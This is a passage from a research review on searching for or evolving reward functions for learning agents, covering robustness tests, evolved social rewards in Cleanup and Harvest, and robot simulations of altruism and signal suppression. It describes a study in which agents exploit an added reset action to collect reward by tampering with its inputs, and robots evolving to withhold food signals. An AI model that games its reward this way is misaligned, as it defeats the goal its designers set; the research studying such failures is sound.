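Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, say there is a severe lack of comparison between methods of this kind. The compute figures below come from different tasks and machines, so they give a sense of scale but can't be used to rank the methods.

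| Method | Cost of the search | Readability | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| gradient through one update | 50 million steps per Atari game, including the agent's own learning | low: a large network | one policy update |
| gradient over many lifetimes | 200,000 reward updates, each averaged over 64 lives | low: researchers infer the drive from the rewards in chosen situations | five updates, then an estimate for the rest of life |
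| population with event weights | 30 agents, about 450,000 games each | high: 13 named weights | results of whole matches |
| curiosity programs | 26,000 programs, 13 processor-days | mixed: some short programs are still obscure | whole life, 2,500 steps in the grid-world search |
| reward code from a language model (*Eureka*) | 80 candidates per run, each with a trained agent | high: ordinary code | performance after training |

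The horizon matters most for social drives. A favour harms the giver immediately, while its benefit to the giver may depend on a partner slowly learning whom to trust. A gradient computed through only one update would include the harm but not the benefit, so it could push a useful drive towards zero. Researchers who let agents learn what incentives to give one another face the same difficulty. Estimating future fitness helps only if the estimate correctly accounts for how the other agents will change. Scoring whole lives avoids this problem, but each reward function must then be tested over many lives, and in a group its score also depends on which other reward functions are present.

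## Tests that change the learner or the world after the search

An outer loop scores reward functions with particular learners in particular worlds. The rewards that Zheng and colleagues trained over many lifetimes kept working after the researchers rearranged the agents' controls. But a learner can also start to plan further ahead or live longer, and a world can contain things that the search did not. The winning reward function can then fail in different ways:

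- The learner no longer has the weakness that the reward made up for. The reward is now like a crutch after the leg has healed, and it gets in the way.
- A stronger learner finds a loophole, a way to collect reward without gaining fitness, that weaker learners missed. In the stick example, only the full planner entered the workshop.
- The world contains an event that was missing from the search, so selection had no chance to reject reward functions that respond badly to it.

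Crutches and loopholes cause trouble only when the learner changes, but a missing event can ruin even the learner used in the search.

### Better planning and longer lives

Sorg and colleagues varied planning depth in a small world where a simulated bird hunts worms in three dead-end corridors. This bird always sees the worm, unlike the forager that kept returning to an empty corridor, and never has to plan more than eight steps ahead to eat it. For each depth from 0 to 9, the researchers searched for the best reward weights on eating and on doing what the bird had not done recently. At some middle depths, the best reward raised fitness at least as much as two more steps of planning did, but from depth 8 on it did not raise fitness.

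The gain vanished as the learner improved, but this doesn't show that the best reward moved steadily towards the fitness-based one, because Sorg and colleagues did not publish the weights for each planning depth. They also ran a new search at every depth, so they never tested a good planner with the reward chosen for a poor one. With that reward, a good planner might leave a worm it could see to do something it had not done lately.

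In another test by Sorg and colleagues, the best reward hardly changed. A jointed arm hangs from a fixed point and has a motor only at its elbow, and the agent must learn to swing the tip up to a certain height. The agent cannot keep a separate value for every position, so it divides each angle and speed into intervals. They varied the number of intervals. The best reward they found was always about the height of the tip minus 0.1, and it helped at every resolution except the coarsest. But this is a weak test of what happens as a learner improves, because finer intervals also make it harder to apply what the agent learned in one position to another.

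The experiment with worms and fish in Sorg's thesis gives more direct evidence. The best reward function changed from favouring worms to favouring fish when the agent's lifetime reached 26,000 steps. Sorg also followed two agents over time, one with the best reward for a lifetime of 25,000 steps and one with the best for 26,000. The first soon gained a steady 0.04 per step from worms. The second took about 12,000 steps to learn to fish, then gained faster and was ahead by step 26,000. An agent that received the first reward but lived much longer would therefore fall further and further behind the second by eating worms.

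When the agent lived longer, the best reward function came to rank fish above worms, as fitness does. But it punished eating worms, even though eating one slightly increases fitness. The more randomly the agent acted, the longer it had to live before fishing became worth rewarding, because an agent carrying a worm to the fish can eat it by accident on the way.

### New worlds that expose the same weakness

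Sorg and colleagues also kept the same learner and changed the world. Their agent planned thoroughly but used a simplified model of the world. In one world, it could not tell the two squares of a dark room apart. With the fitness-based reward, it kept entering and leaving on the same side, expecting to come out on the other. In a second world, a fan blew it away from the worm whenever it stood on a certain square. It kept trying to push through, although walking around was quicker.

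The reward could depend on eating, on how wrong the agent's recent predictions had been, and on how rarely it had tried an action. In both worlds, the best reward function punished prediction errors heavily, and the agent took the long way round. The researchers then swapped the two reward functions:

| Reward | Worms per step, dark room | Worms per step, fan |
|---|---|---|
| fitness-based | 0.0138 | 0.0335 |
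| best for the dark room | 0.0895 | 0.0782 |
| best for the fan | 0.0896 | 0.0806 |
| best behaviour that avoids the obstacle | 0.0903 | 0.0826 |

Each reward worked almost as well in the other world because it tracked the agent's own errors instead of darkness or wind. It might also keep working if the learner improved. An agent with an accurate model would make only chance errors, so the penalty would shrink and the agent could walk straight through the dark room. Sorg and colleagues did not test this. In contrast, a bonus for doing what the agent has not done lately would remain however good the agent became.

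### A search over four drives

In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) took a reward function found by search and tested it on a new task and a new exploit. The paper is a single-author preprint, but Metoyer published the planned tests before the search began, which makes it hard to pick favourable ones afterwards.

The agents lived in MiniGrid, a collection of small puzzle worlds with keys, doors and boxes. Each reward function had four needs, one for each of these events: seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, and toggling a door or box. A need hₖ lies between 0 and 1 and starts each attempt at the task at 0.5. On every step it changes to

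hₖ′ = hₖ + gₖ − sₖeₖ

with any result below 0 or above 1 cut off at that limit. Here gₖ is the rate at which the need refills, sₖ is the relief that the event brings, and eₖ is 1 if the event has just happened and 0 otherwise. The needs together make up a drive, and the agent's intrinsic reward is the fall in that drive:

D(h) = Σₖ wₖhₖ²

r = D(h) − D(h′)

This is close to Keramati and Gutkin's formula, with game events in place of bodily variables. The weight wₖ can be negative, which makes the event punishing. The twelve numbers to search are four weights, four reliefs and four refill rates. The agent learned from r plus the task's own reward, using PPO, a common algorithm that adjusts a policy in small steps.

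Metoyer tried 120 reward functions drawn at random and another 120 from CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that concentrates new candidates around earlier successes. Metoyer used each candidate to train three agents on each of two tasks, for about two million steps per agent. Fitness was the agent's success rate averaged over all of training, which Metoyer calls the area, so it reflects both how early and how well an agent learns. Metoyer then used the three best candidates from each method to train ten new agents per task, for a total of 1,560 training runs across both stages.

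The second round was worth running. The score of the reward function that Metoyer finally chose from the evolutionary search fell from 0.692 to 0.596, while the score of the one from the random search rose from 0.610 to 0.632. The highest of many noisy scores tend to be lucky ones, which could explain the fall but not the rise. Metoyer suggests that random search kept up because only a few choices mattered, namely positive weights on picking up and toggling, with no refilling of those two needs. About one random candidate in 16 would get all of these right.

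The final comparison used 20 new agents for each reward and task. One task, KeyCorridor, had played no part in the search. To succeed at it, an agent must open a side room, take the key, and then unlock another door to reach the target. The table gives the average area, with the number of agents that learned to succeed reliably in brackets:

| Reward | KeyCorridor (new) | DoorKey | UnlockPickup |
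|---|---|---|---|
| task only | 0.004 (0) | 0.286 (8) | 0.003 (0) |
| task plus bonus for new views | 0.064 (0) | 0.603 (17) | 0.006 (0) |
| random-search winner | 0.298 (0) | 0.867 (20) | 0.294 (3) |
| evolutionary winner | 0.457 (4) | 0.837 (20) | 0.349 (8) |
| earlier hand-designed drives | 0.768 (20) | 0.903 (20) | 0.073 (1) |

The evolutionary winner clearly helped on the new task, but only 4 of its 20 agents met the standard of 90 per cent success at the end of training. It beat the random-search winner on the new task, but not reliably on the tasks used for selection. The comparison included only one winner from each method, so it can't show which search method is better.

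The hand-designed drives had an advantage on KeyCorridor. They counted only picking up a key and opening the door that was locked at the start, and all their needs refilled. Metoyer suggests that the evolutionary winner did worse because it rewards only one toggle per attempt, so the agent may use up that reward on the side-room door and have no drive left to open the locked one. Nobody has tested this, and the hand-designed reward differed from the winner in both its events and its refilling. On UnlockPickup, where the hand-designed reward had to use general events, it did far worse than the evolutionary winner. The searched drives carried over to a new task of the same general kind, but knowing which events mattered helped more.

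### A free way to satisfy every need

MiniGrid also has an action that normally does nothing. Metoyer changed it to set all four needs to zero just before the program computed the reward. Using this action is a form of reward tampering, in which an agent raises its reward by altering the reward function's inputs without doing what the reward is meant to encourage.

The formula shows why a reset produces reward. In the evolutionary winner, picking something up has a weight of 0.632. The need starts at 0.5, so emptying it gives a reward of 0.632 × 0.5² = 0.158. The same calculation gives 0.242 for dropping, 0.102 for toggling and 0.139 for a new view. An agent would normally have to find a key and a door to collect all four rewards, but a reset on the first step gives it the whole 0.64. This is the most the drives can give in one attempt, because the rewards add up to the drive at the start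 minus the drive at the end.

Metoyer predicted from this calculation that learning would collapse. On DoorKey, new agents reached an area of 0.829 without the reset and 0.136 with it. All 20 solved the task without the reset, but only four did with it. The area with the reset was also lower than the 0.286 of agents with the task reward alone, though this comparison uses different sets of runs and was not one of the formal tests.

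In the last tenth of training, the agents pressed the reset on 7.9 per cent of steps, less than the 14.3 per cent expected from choosing at random among the seven actions. Their behaviour stayed fairly random, while agents without the reset settled on a definite policy. The formula may explain this. After a reset, the needs for picking up, dropping and toggling are empty and never refill, so these events give no reward for the rest of the attempt and can no longer guide the agent to the key and the door.

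An ideal learner should lose little here, because it could press once, collect 0.64, and then solve the task for the task's own reward. The learner that collapsed was the same kind the search had used, and it still needed guidance. The collapse is therefore an example of a missing event and doesn't show what happens when a stronger learner discovers a loophole that was there all along.

No result found so far settles what a highly capable learner would do with a reward function selected for weaker ones. Sorg's planners and Metoyer's agents all worked on small problems, and Metoyer used only one reward function, one learning algorithm and one task to test tampering. A ceiling like the one on Metoyer's drives would limit the reward an agent could get from a loophole, but it would protect fitness only if the agent could get more reward by doing the task.

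### Worlds that the agents change themselves

In a population, an agent's world can change even if no experimenter changes it. Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020) point out in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* that each agent's environment includes the behaviour of all the others. Singh and colleagues' equation defines a fixed optimal reward function when only one agent learns, because that agent's environment stays the same. If the others learn too, the fitness that a given behaviour brings can change, and the optimal reward function changes with it.

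For example, suppose some agents inherit a liking for shade because edible mushrooms grow there. While these agents are rare, they eat well and leave many offspring. Once most agents like shade, they pick all the mushrooms there, and the same liking now lowers fitness, even though the reward function is unchanged and the learners are no better than before. Spite in the lake example similarly lost its advantage once about 13 per cent of the population was spiteful.

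Selection can correct such a mismatch, but only over generations. If behaviour changes faster than that, inherited rewards will always suit an earlier population. Abrantes and colleagues conclude that the reward function has no clear fixed point to evolve towards. This does not hold in general, because Alger and Weibull's models do have stable preferences. But those models hold the game and the assortment constant, and agents that eat, breed and compete for space can change both.

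Abrantes and colleagues avoid the drift by fixing the reward instead of evolving it. They reward every agent for the survival and reproduction of its genes, including copies carried by relatives, so the reward stays in line with fitness whatever the other agents do. In two simple simulated worlds, agents trained this way survived and spread their genes better than agents from a leading evolutionary algorithm, but that comparison doesn't measure how far evolved rewards drift. The method also works only in a simulation, where a program can track every gene and send the agents the result. Because it rewards fitness directly, it lacks the intermediate drives that help bounded learners. Abrantes and colleagues say that their reward is not guaranteed to be optimal.

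### Whether shaping, varied worlds or continued search would help

Potential-based shaping guards against loopholes because its bonuses cancel over a life and a full planner can't gain from them. Metoyer's drives are already close to this form, since each reward is the change in a potential equal to −D, apart from discounting and the needs left over at the end. Learning still collapsed, because the reset had removed the learner's guidance.

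Shaping can also keep a limited learner from getting the full benefit of a better reward. Sorg compared potential-based rewards with less restricted ones in the board game Othello, using a program that tried out 100 continuations before each move. When the program looked 2 moves ahead, the less restricted rewards were no better. At 16 moves, the program won clearly more often with them, and at 32 the best reward of each kind did about equally well. Looking further ahead does not necessarily make a planner stronger if it can still try only 100 continuations, because these cover a smaller share of the possible futures.

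Metoyer recommends selecting rewards in more varied worlds, with several doors, distracting objects and any exploits the designer can foresee. Metoyer did not test this, but the twelve-number formula contains reward functions that discourage a reset. One gives the drop need a weight of −1, no relief and no refilling. Dropping things then never changes this need, so the need has no effect in an ordinary world. A reset empties it, which reduces the agent's reward by 0.25. If the other three weights are positive and add up to less than 1, and none of those needs refill, a reset always causes a net loss of reward.

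A search could select for this guard only if its worlds included resets. Giving up the reward for dropping might not matter much, since the random-search winner slightly punished drops and did about as well on the tasks used for selection. It is unknown whether PPO would learn well with such a reward. The guard works only against this one exploit, so a designer would still have to think of the others. More varied worlds are a more promising remedy when different worlds expose the same weakness in the learner, as the dark room and the fan did.

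The remaining option is to keep adjusting the reward after the search. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) presents a method for doing this during the agent's life. Sorg's thesis reports a test with a bird whose model of the world left out the walls between the corridors. Its reward had 324 adjustable numbers, one for each combination of situation and action. With a fixed reward, the bird did badly however far ahead it planned. With continued adjustment, it eventually reached the best possible behaviour at every planning depth tested, but took more than ten times as long as with a correct model.

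Continuing the search can help only if the permitted rewards include a better one. When the bird could no longer see the worm from a distance, adjusting a reward based only on what the bird sensed and did at that moment didn't help, because such a reward couldn't take into account where the bird had already looked. A reward based on how recently the bird had visited each place did help.

The method also needs a measure of fitness throughout life, which the agents in the two-loop procedure never receive. Task success provides this measure for Metoyer's agents, so continued search might detect the collapse and reduce the weights, though nobody has tried it. This correction would come too late for some failures. Sorg's proof that the adjustments converge assumes that the agent's long-run results don't depend on where it starts. An agent that has entered a workshop it can never leave violates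 that assumption, and no later change to its reward can restore the lost fitness.

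## Experiments that evolve social rewards in groups of learning agents

Most of the searches so far scored agents that lived alone. An outer loop that scores agents living in groups can also favour rewards for what happens to others. The capture-the-flag experiment was a weak test of this, because a player lost nothing by helping a teammate. At DeepMind, Wang, Hughes and colleagues ran a stronger test in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (2019), using two games in which an agent that helps the group collects less food than its partners.

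### Cleanup and Harvest

Both games come from *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018). In each game, five agents move about a grid for 1,000 steps, see only the squares around them, and gain 1 point for each apple they collect.

In Cleanup, apples grow in a field some distance from a river. Waste builds up in the river and slows the growth of apples until none appear. Each game begins with the river too dirty for any apples to grow. An agent can clean the river, but it has to leave the field to do so and gets no reward for it, while the others collect the apples that the cleaning makes possible.

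In Harvest, apples grow back only near other apples. On each step, the chance of a new apple is 5 per cent if at least three others lie within two squares, 2 per cent if there are two, 0.5 per cent if there is one, and zero if there are none. An agent that strips a patch gets its apples sooner, but the patch then stays bare for the rest of the game.

In both games, an agent can also fine another player. This costs the agent 1 point and the target 50.

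These are social dilemmas in which selfishness brings immediate gains but does damage that builds up slowly. To check this, Hughes and colleagues forced some agents to be selfish, for example by taking away their ability to clean, and compared their scores with those of cooperators. Groups of cooperators did better than groups of selfish agents, but an individual could still gain by being selfish.

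### Envy and guilt designed by hand

Ordinary learning agents fail at both games. Hughes and colleagues therefore gave agents a reward adapted from a 1999 model by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, in which people dislike having less than others and also dislike having more. The reward of agent i on each step is

uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) · Σⱼ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σⱼ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0)

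Here rᵢ is the number of points the agent has just gained, N is the number of players, and the sums run over the other players j. Each player's e is a running total of its points, in which older points count for progressively less. The formula uses these totals because players rarely collect apples at the same moment. The weight α penalises having less than others, which resembles envy, and β penalises having more, which resembles guilt. The researchers supplied this formula and searched only for the two weights. They got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05.

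A guilt weight of 0.05 can outweigh the reward for an apple, because the penalty continues until the apple fades from the total. In Wang and colleagues' later experiment, the total fades by 2.5 per cent per step and the agent discounts the future by 1 per cent per step. At those rates and this weight, an agent already ahead of all four partners gets 1 point for collecting another apple but incurs about 1.4 points of added guilt.

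Guilt worked well in Cleanup, where groups of five guilty agents settled into having two of them clean regularly. An agent with too many apples can reduce its guilt by cleaning, which produces apples for the others. Envy did not help in Cleanup, because fining a player does not make cleaning more attractive.

In Harvest, guilt helped only slightly, but envy helped a great deal, even when only one of the five agents had it. That agent fined players who collected apples too fast. Fining can lower the agent's envy penalty. For example, suppose one player has a recent total of 10 and the other four, including the envious agent, have 2 each. With α = 5, envy subtracts 5 × 8/4 = 10 points from the envious agent's reward on every step. If it gives up 1 point to fine the leader, the leader's total drops to −40. The agent is now one point behind each of the other three players, so its penalty falls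 to 5 × 3/4 = 3.75. The fines kept apples growing but wasted much of what the group collected.

The envy and guilt signals helped partly because they came early. When Hughes and colleagues delayed either signal, it no longer helped. Both signals penalise an agent soon after a selfish act, long before the apples run out, so they help a learner that would struggle to connect the act with the shortage. Singh and colleagues' reward for opening boxes gave a lone forager a similar early signal.

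Agents with the hand-designed guilt reward were also easy to exploit, and guilt led to cooperation only if nearly every agent had it. Hughes and colleagues left open whether evolution could produce such a reward.

### A population of 50 agents

Wang and colleagues replaced the formula with a small neural network whose output is added to the agent's points:

u(f) = v₁ · max(w₁·f + b₁, 0) + v₂ · max(w₂·f + b₂, 0)

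The list f has five numbers, one for each player, with the agent's own first. In one version, these numbers are the players' recent points, fading as before. In the other, they are the points each player expects to gain, taken from its value estimates. The network has two units. Each computes a weighted sum of the five numbers using its weights w, adds a constant b, and passes on the result if it is positive. Multiplying that result by the weight v makes it a reward or a punishment. The outer loop has 14 numbers to set in total.

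The researchers trained 50 agents and drew five for each game. After a trial period of 4 million steps, the outer loop could replace weak agents with copies of stronger ones, as in capture the flag. It also sometimes changed a reward weight by 0.1. Fitness was based on game points and excluded the network's output.

Wang and colleagues chose the five agents for each game either at random or by ranking agents on recent cooperativeness and grouping those of similar rank. In Cleanup, cooperativeness meant time spent cleaning in the last game. In Harvest, it meant scoring below the group's average. The Harvest measure is crude, because an agent that is merely bad at finding apples also counts as cooperative.

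They also varied who had which reward network. Some agents had none and some had their own. In a third arrangement, the outer loop kept a separate population of reward networks and gave the same one to all five players in a game. It then selected policies by each player's own points and reward networks by the group's total. The results with recent points as inputs were:

| Reward network | Partners | Cleanup | Harvest |
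|---|---|---|---|
| none | random | group total near 0 | group total near 400 |
| none | similar | no improvement | no improvement |
| each agent's own | random | no improvement | moderate improvement |
| each agent's own | similar | very high | very high |
| shared by the group | random | very high | very high |

In Harvest, the group scores a total of 400 if everyone collects apples as fast as possible. The shared networks did about as well as Hughes and colleagues' hand-designed rewards. In Harvest, they also led to nearly equal scores and to fewer fines than individual networks did. Networks based on expected points did worse and were less stable, probably because they help little until the agents have learned to predict their own points.

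### What the evolved weights reward

In Cleanup, one of the two output weights v ended up close to zero, so only one unit had much effect. Wang and colleagues conclude that it was enough for agents to find other players' rewards rewarding. In Harvest, both weights were large and had opposite signs, and they suggest that agents also needed to stop others from taking too many apples.

Two opposed units could do this, as an invented example shows. Let S be the players' combined recent points. One unit gives a reward of S, and the other subtracts 2(S − 20) whenever S is above 20. The total reward rises until S reaches 20, then falls, reaching zero when S is 40. An agent with this reward would therefore earn the most when the group eats, but not too quickly.

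The evolved reward matched Hughes and colleagues' hand-designed one in performance but had a different form. Wang and colleagues say that its output weights roughly correspond to combinations of the envy and guilt weights, but the resemblance is limited. The weights w tended to be positive, so each unit added the players' points together, including the agent's own, and could not by itself detect that one player was ahead of another. Hughes and colleagues' formula also compares the agent with each of its four partners separately, which a network of two units cannot do.

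A high group score also leaves the agents' motive unclear, because in these games each agent may gain from keeping the others productive. Hughes and colleagues tested their hand-designed rewards more directly by putting two agents in separate rooms. In one game, one agent had all the apples and could press a button to send its uneaten apples to the other room. Agents with the guilt reward pressed it, although this could only reduce their own points. In another game, the agent with fewer apples could destroy the other's, and agents with the envy reward did so although they gained no points. Wang and colleagues did not test the evolved rewards this way.

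Wang and colleagues also assumed that agents know one another's rewards perfectly. Real animals have to judge from signs such as a smile or a frown, which can be wrong or faked. They suggest studying noisy signals and deception next. So far, the experiment shows only that regard for others can evolve when agents can't fake how well off they are.

### The reward or the grouping?

Cooperation required both a reward that depended on others and some structure in how the outer loop formed or scored groups. Grouping cooperative agents together had no effect if they had no reward network. In Cleanup, giving each agent its own reward network also had no effect if partners were random, which fits the prediction that agents become selfish when they meet at random and can't see each other's preferences.

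The shared network changes two things at once. All five players have the same reward, and the outer loop scores that reward by the group's total. But when the players share a network, its average score per player is the group total divided by five, so ranking networks by either number should give the same order, apart from chance.

Suppose a reward network makes one agent clean, so that the agent loses 10 apples and each of its four partners gains 5. If only the cleaner has this network, the cleaner loses 10 apples while its partners, which have competing networks, gain 20 in total. If all five agents have it, they gain 10 in total, or 2 each on average. Selection then favours the network even if the outer loop uses only individual scores. Assortment is complete in this second case, so by Hamilton's rule a reward for helping spreads whenever the partners' total gain exceeds the helper's loss.

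Sharing the network is therefore enough to explain the result. Group scoring might also be enough, but Wang and colleagues did not test separate networks scored on the group total.

Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* that an agent rewarded with the group's total can't tell from that reward whose action earned it. If one player does something useful while another gets in the way, both receive the same reward. Wang and colleagues avoided some of this difficulty by using the group total only in the outer loop. Within a game, each agent still learned from its own points and the network's output.

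The outer loop found how much an agent should value other players' success and whether that value should have a limit. The researchers supplied the other players' points as inputs and chose the rules for grouping and scoring. In nature, something such as kinship or a shared culture has to create that structure. Wang and colleagues suggest that a shared network could represent a cultural norm, which spreads when the groups that follow it do well. This interpretation fits their experiment better than genetic inheritance does, because an agent kept what it had learned when it received a new reward network between games.

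### Cooperative play without a social reward

Agents can also appear cooperative when their reward ignores other agents. Muszyński, Hofmann and Wang (2021), in *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution*, searched for reward functions in Pong, a video game in which two players hit a ball back and forth. The reward depended only on whether the ball was behind the opponent's paddle, between the paddles, or behind the agent's own. Each region could give 0 or 1, so there were eight possible reward functions. An evolutionary procedure repeatedly removed the worst function for each of three goals: winning, losing and cooperating.

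The researchers defined cooperation as making rallies last, so they supplied the cooperative goal themselves. The winning reward for this goal gave the agent 1 on every step unless the ball was behind its own paddle. With this reward, rallies lasted 187 steps on average, compared with 96 for random play. A reward given only while the ball was between the paddles did equally well. The winning reward effectively rewards the agent for not missing, which would also suit a purely competitive player. No social term evolved, because the reward could depend on what happened to the opponent only through where the ball went.

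Selfish agents can also learn to reward each other for help. In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020), each agent had a network that decided how much extra reward to give other agents for their actions. The recipients updated their policies using their own points plus these rewards, and everyone played again. Each giver then followed a meta-gradient, taken through the recipients' learning, to adjust the rewards it gave so as to increase its own points minus a penalty for giving.

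The researchers tested this in a game where one agent must lose 1 point by pulling a lever so that another can leave through a door and gain 10. Ordinary learners never got a positive total. Pairs that could learn to give each other points came close to the maximum total of 9, with one agent pulling the lever and the other giving it points for doing so. When giving points was just another action, agents succeeded only sometimes. Giving points changes the recipient's behaviour over many later rounds, and an agent that learns only from the current round can't learn from this effect.

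In a two-player version of Cleanup, one agent cleaned while the other collected almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. These pairs collected more than inequity-averse agents did. But the rewarding agent was still learning to maximize only its own points. When Yang and colleagues paired such an agent with an ordinary learner in a prisoner's dilemma, it rewarded its partner for cooperating and then defected. The researchers had built in the ability to give rewards, and the agents learned which actions to reward without having to evolve anything like kindness.

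Giving a reward to another agent also did not reduce the points the giver learned from. Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, point out that this changes the original game, because recipients get rewards that nobody has given up.

### Whether social rewards survive a change of payoffs

In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) tested learned payments and inequity aversion in a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators get −1 each and two defectors get −2 each. If only one agent defects, it gets 0 and its partner gets −3. Learned payments led to cooperation with these payoffs but worked less well when the researchers multiplied the payoffs. Yang and colleagues had capped payments at 3 in this game. If all payoffs were ten times larger, an agent would gain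 10 points by defecting against a cooperator, which a payment of 3 could not offset.

Inequity aversion failed with both the original and the multiplied payoffs, and its formula shows that the guilt weight, β, was too low. With Hughes and colleagues' weight of 0.05, an agent that defects against a cooperator gets 0 − 0.05 × 3 = −0.15, which is still better than the −1 it would get by cooperating. Guilt removes this temptation only if β is above 1/3, and multiplying every payoff by the same number doesn't change that threshold. The 0.05 weight worked best in Cleanup and Harvest, where guilt can build up over many steps, but in this game the agents meet in single moves.

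The evolved networks may be more sensitive than the formula to the size of rewards, because they contain fixed constants. In the invented Harvest reward, the group's eating lowers an agent's reward once S is above 20. If each apple gave 10 points instead of 1, a tenth as many apples would reach that limit, and agents might punish sustainable harvesting. Every apple in Wang and colleagues' experiment gave 1 point, so the experiment did not test this.

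Altmann and colleagues propose a rule that adapts to the payoffs. An agent that has done at least as well as it expected sends its neighbours the reward it received. Each neighbour replies with the difference between its own average reward and that number, and both adjust their rewards in response. In the prisoner's dilemma, this swaps the payoffs when only one agent defects, so the defector gets −3 and the cooperator gets 0. Cooperating is then better whatever the partner does, and it remains better if all payoffs are multiplied by the same positive number. The researchers designed this social term themselves. It depends on honest reports, because an agent that sends a false difference can impose a penalty on a partner that did nothing wrong.

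### Care for a particular other

Most of these rewards concern the group as a whole. In Cleanup, the evolved network rewarded an agent for other players' points, but there was no advantage in favouring one player over another. Wang and colleagues attribute the arbitrary weights on individual players to the random order in which new partners arrived for each game. If a reward weighted everyone equally, an agent would receive the same reward when one partner had eight apples and three had none as when four partners had two each. A parent with such a reward would value feeding its own child no more than feeding a neighbour's.

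Care for a dependant is different because it is directed at one individual, whether or not that individual is useful. None of the experiments with Cleanup, Harvest, Pong or the prisoner's dilemma includes an agent that cannot survive alone, so they could not have produced this kind of care.

Kong and colleagues do let an agent treat each partner differently. Their agents give away part of their reward, and each partner's share depends on how friendly it seems. To estimate friendliness, an agent compares the return it expects after the partner's actual move with the average it would expect across the moves the partner might have made. A partner gets a larger gift if it behaves better than expected and nothing if it behaves worse. The researchers supplied this rule, which resembles gratitude more than parental care. It ignores how badly the partner needs help, and it has no friendliness to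 measure in a newborn that can do nothing for its parent.

The inclusive-fitness reward that Rosseau and colleagues set by hand comes closer, because weighting payoffs by genetic similarity allows ties that do not follow group lines. Suppose A shares 60 per cent of its genes with B and with C, while B and C share only 20 per cent with each other. If cooperation requires more than 50 per cent, A would cooperate with both, while B and C would fight each other. But the experiments included no parents or young.

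They plan a larger world in which an agent that reproduces gives a quarter of its health and resources to its offspring. One reward they propose would give each agent a point for every other agent that survives another step, multiplied by their genetic similarity. A newborn without mutations would count as much as an adult with the same genes. Parents might still learn to protect newborns, because newborns are in more danger and benefit more from help. They would learn this from a general reward for the survival of their genes. An evolved drive to care would instead make parents respond directly to the young, perhaps to their cries or small size, before learning what those signs meant for survival.

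An outer loop could find such a drive only in a world where the young die without help and offspring inherit their parents' reward functions. The reward functions it searches would also have to take signs of the young's condition, such as hunger, as inputs. An experimenter could then distinguish care from a reward for group success by letting a parent feed either its own young or two hungry strangers. A parent rewarded for the number of agents fed would choose the strangers, while a parent with a drive to care for its young would not.

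## Simulations in which altruism, deception, spite and in-group favouritism evolve

The agents in Cleanup and Harvest could help or fine one another, but they could not send false signals and had no rival groups. Other simulations allow both, but most of these have no reward function. Each agent inherits a fixed rule for responding to what it senses, learns nothing during its life, and has more offspring the better its rule performs. Such simulations can show that selection favours sharing or hiding food in a given world, but not which drive would lead a learning agent to do the same. An agent might share food because it finds other agents' meals rewarding, because it dislikes having more than they do, or because it likes company and food attracts company.

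### Robots that give food away

*A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* (Waibel, Floreano and Keller, 2011) simulated a real wheeled robot a few centimetres long. Eight robots shared a small arena with eight food items, and a robot earned fitness by pushing an item to the white wall. Each robot's 33 genes set the weights of a neural network that steered the wheels and determined whether the robot kept the fitness from an item or gave it away. A robot that kept it gained c. If the robot gave it away, it gained nothing and the other seven split b equally.

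Waibel and colleagues set relatedness by cloning. For a relatedness of 0.75, for example, they grouped one robot with seven copies of another, so two robots picked at random were clones in 42 of 56 cases. The robots looked alike and had no memory of past meetings, so they could not direct their gifts to clones. The researchers combined five levels of relatedness with five ratios of cost to benefit and let 20 populations evolve under each combination for 500 generations.

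Sharing became common whenever relatedness r was greater than c/b and stayed rare whenever r was smaller, as Hamilton's rule predicts. When r equalled c/b, robots shared about half their food on average, but the proportion varied widely between populations because only chance changed it.

Textbook derivations of the rule often assume that mutations have small, separate effects. In two sets of tests on the evolved robots, over 40 per cent of mutations changed foraging performance by more than a quarter, and the effect of a mutation depended on another gene in almost 60 per cent of cases. The experiment shows that the rule can hold even when the genetics are this complicated. It doesn't make the rule easier to apply to animals, because the researchers fixed c and b themselves and a gift was worth the same whatever the other robots did. Animals that help together often achieve more than the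 sum of their separate efforts, which makes costs and benefits hard to measure.

An earlier experiment separates altruism from cooperation that benefits everyone. In *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* (2010), ten robots could push small tokens alone but needed a partner for large ones. A small token earned 1 unit of fitness for the robot that pushed it, while a large one earned 1 unit for every robot in the group. According to *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* (2024), robots evolved to push large tokens together when there were no small ones. When there were both, unrelated robots pushed the small tokens, and only related robots gave up some of their own fitness to push the large ones.

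*Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* reports that unrelated robots without memory that met random partners evolved to help less than they would by accident. The researchers measured accidental help by making the partner invisible, and robots that could see their partner helped less often than this baseline. Robots paired with their own clones helped often.

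### Robots that hide food and mislead others

In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2009), robots could also reveal where food was. Ten unrelated robots searched an arena with food and poison. Both glowed red, and a robot could tell them apart only at very close range. It gained a point for each moment near the food and lost one for each moment near the poison. Each robot also had a blue light that the others could see. Only eight robots could feed at once, so a robot that attracted others risked losing its place. The 20% of all robots with the highest individual scores became the parents of the next generation.

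In the first generations, the robots switched their blue lights on and off at random. Even random light revealed where the food was, because robots that found the food stayed there and their combined light made the spot bluer. Robots soon evolved to approach blue light. Shining near food then attracted competitors, so robots evolved to shine less, especially near the food. The information carried by the light peaked in generation 16 and fell sharply over the next 30 generations.

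Some robots still shone their lights near food even after 500 generations. Hiding food is useful only if other robots follow the light. As the light became a poorer guide, robots evolved to follow it less, so shining near food did less harm to the robot that shone. Selection against shining therefore weakened before the behaviour had disappeared, and mutation kept bringing it back. In the last ten generations, 61.5 per cent of robots never shone near food, but 11.2 per cent shone there more than half the time.

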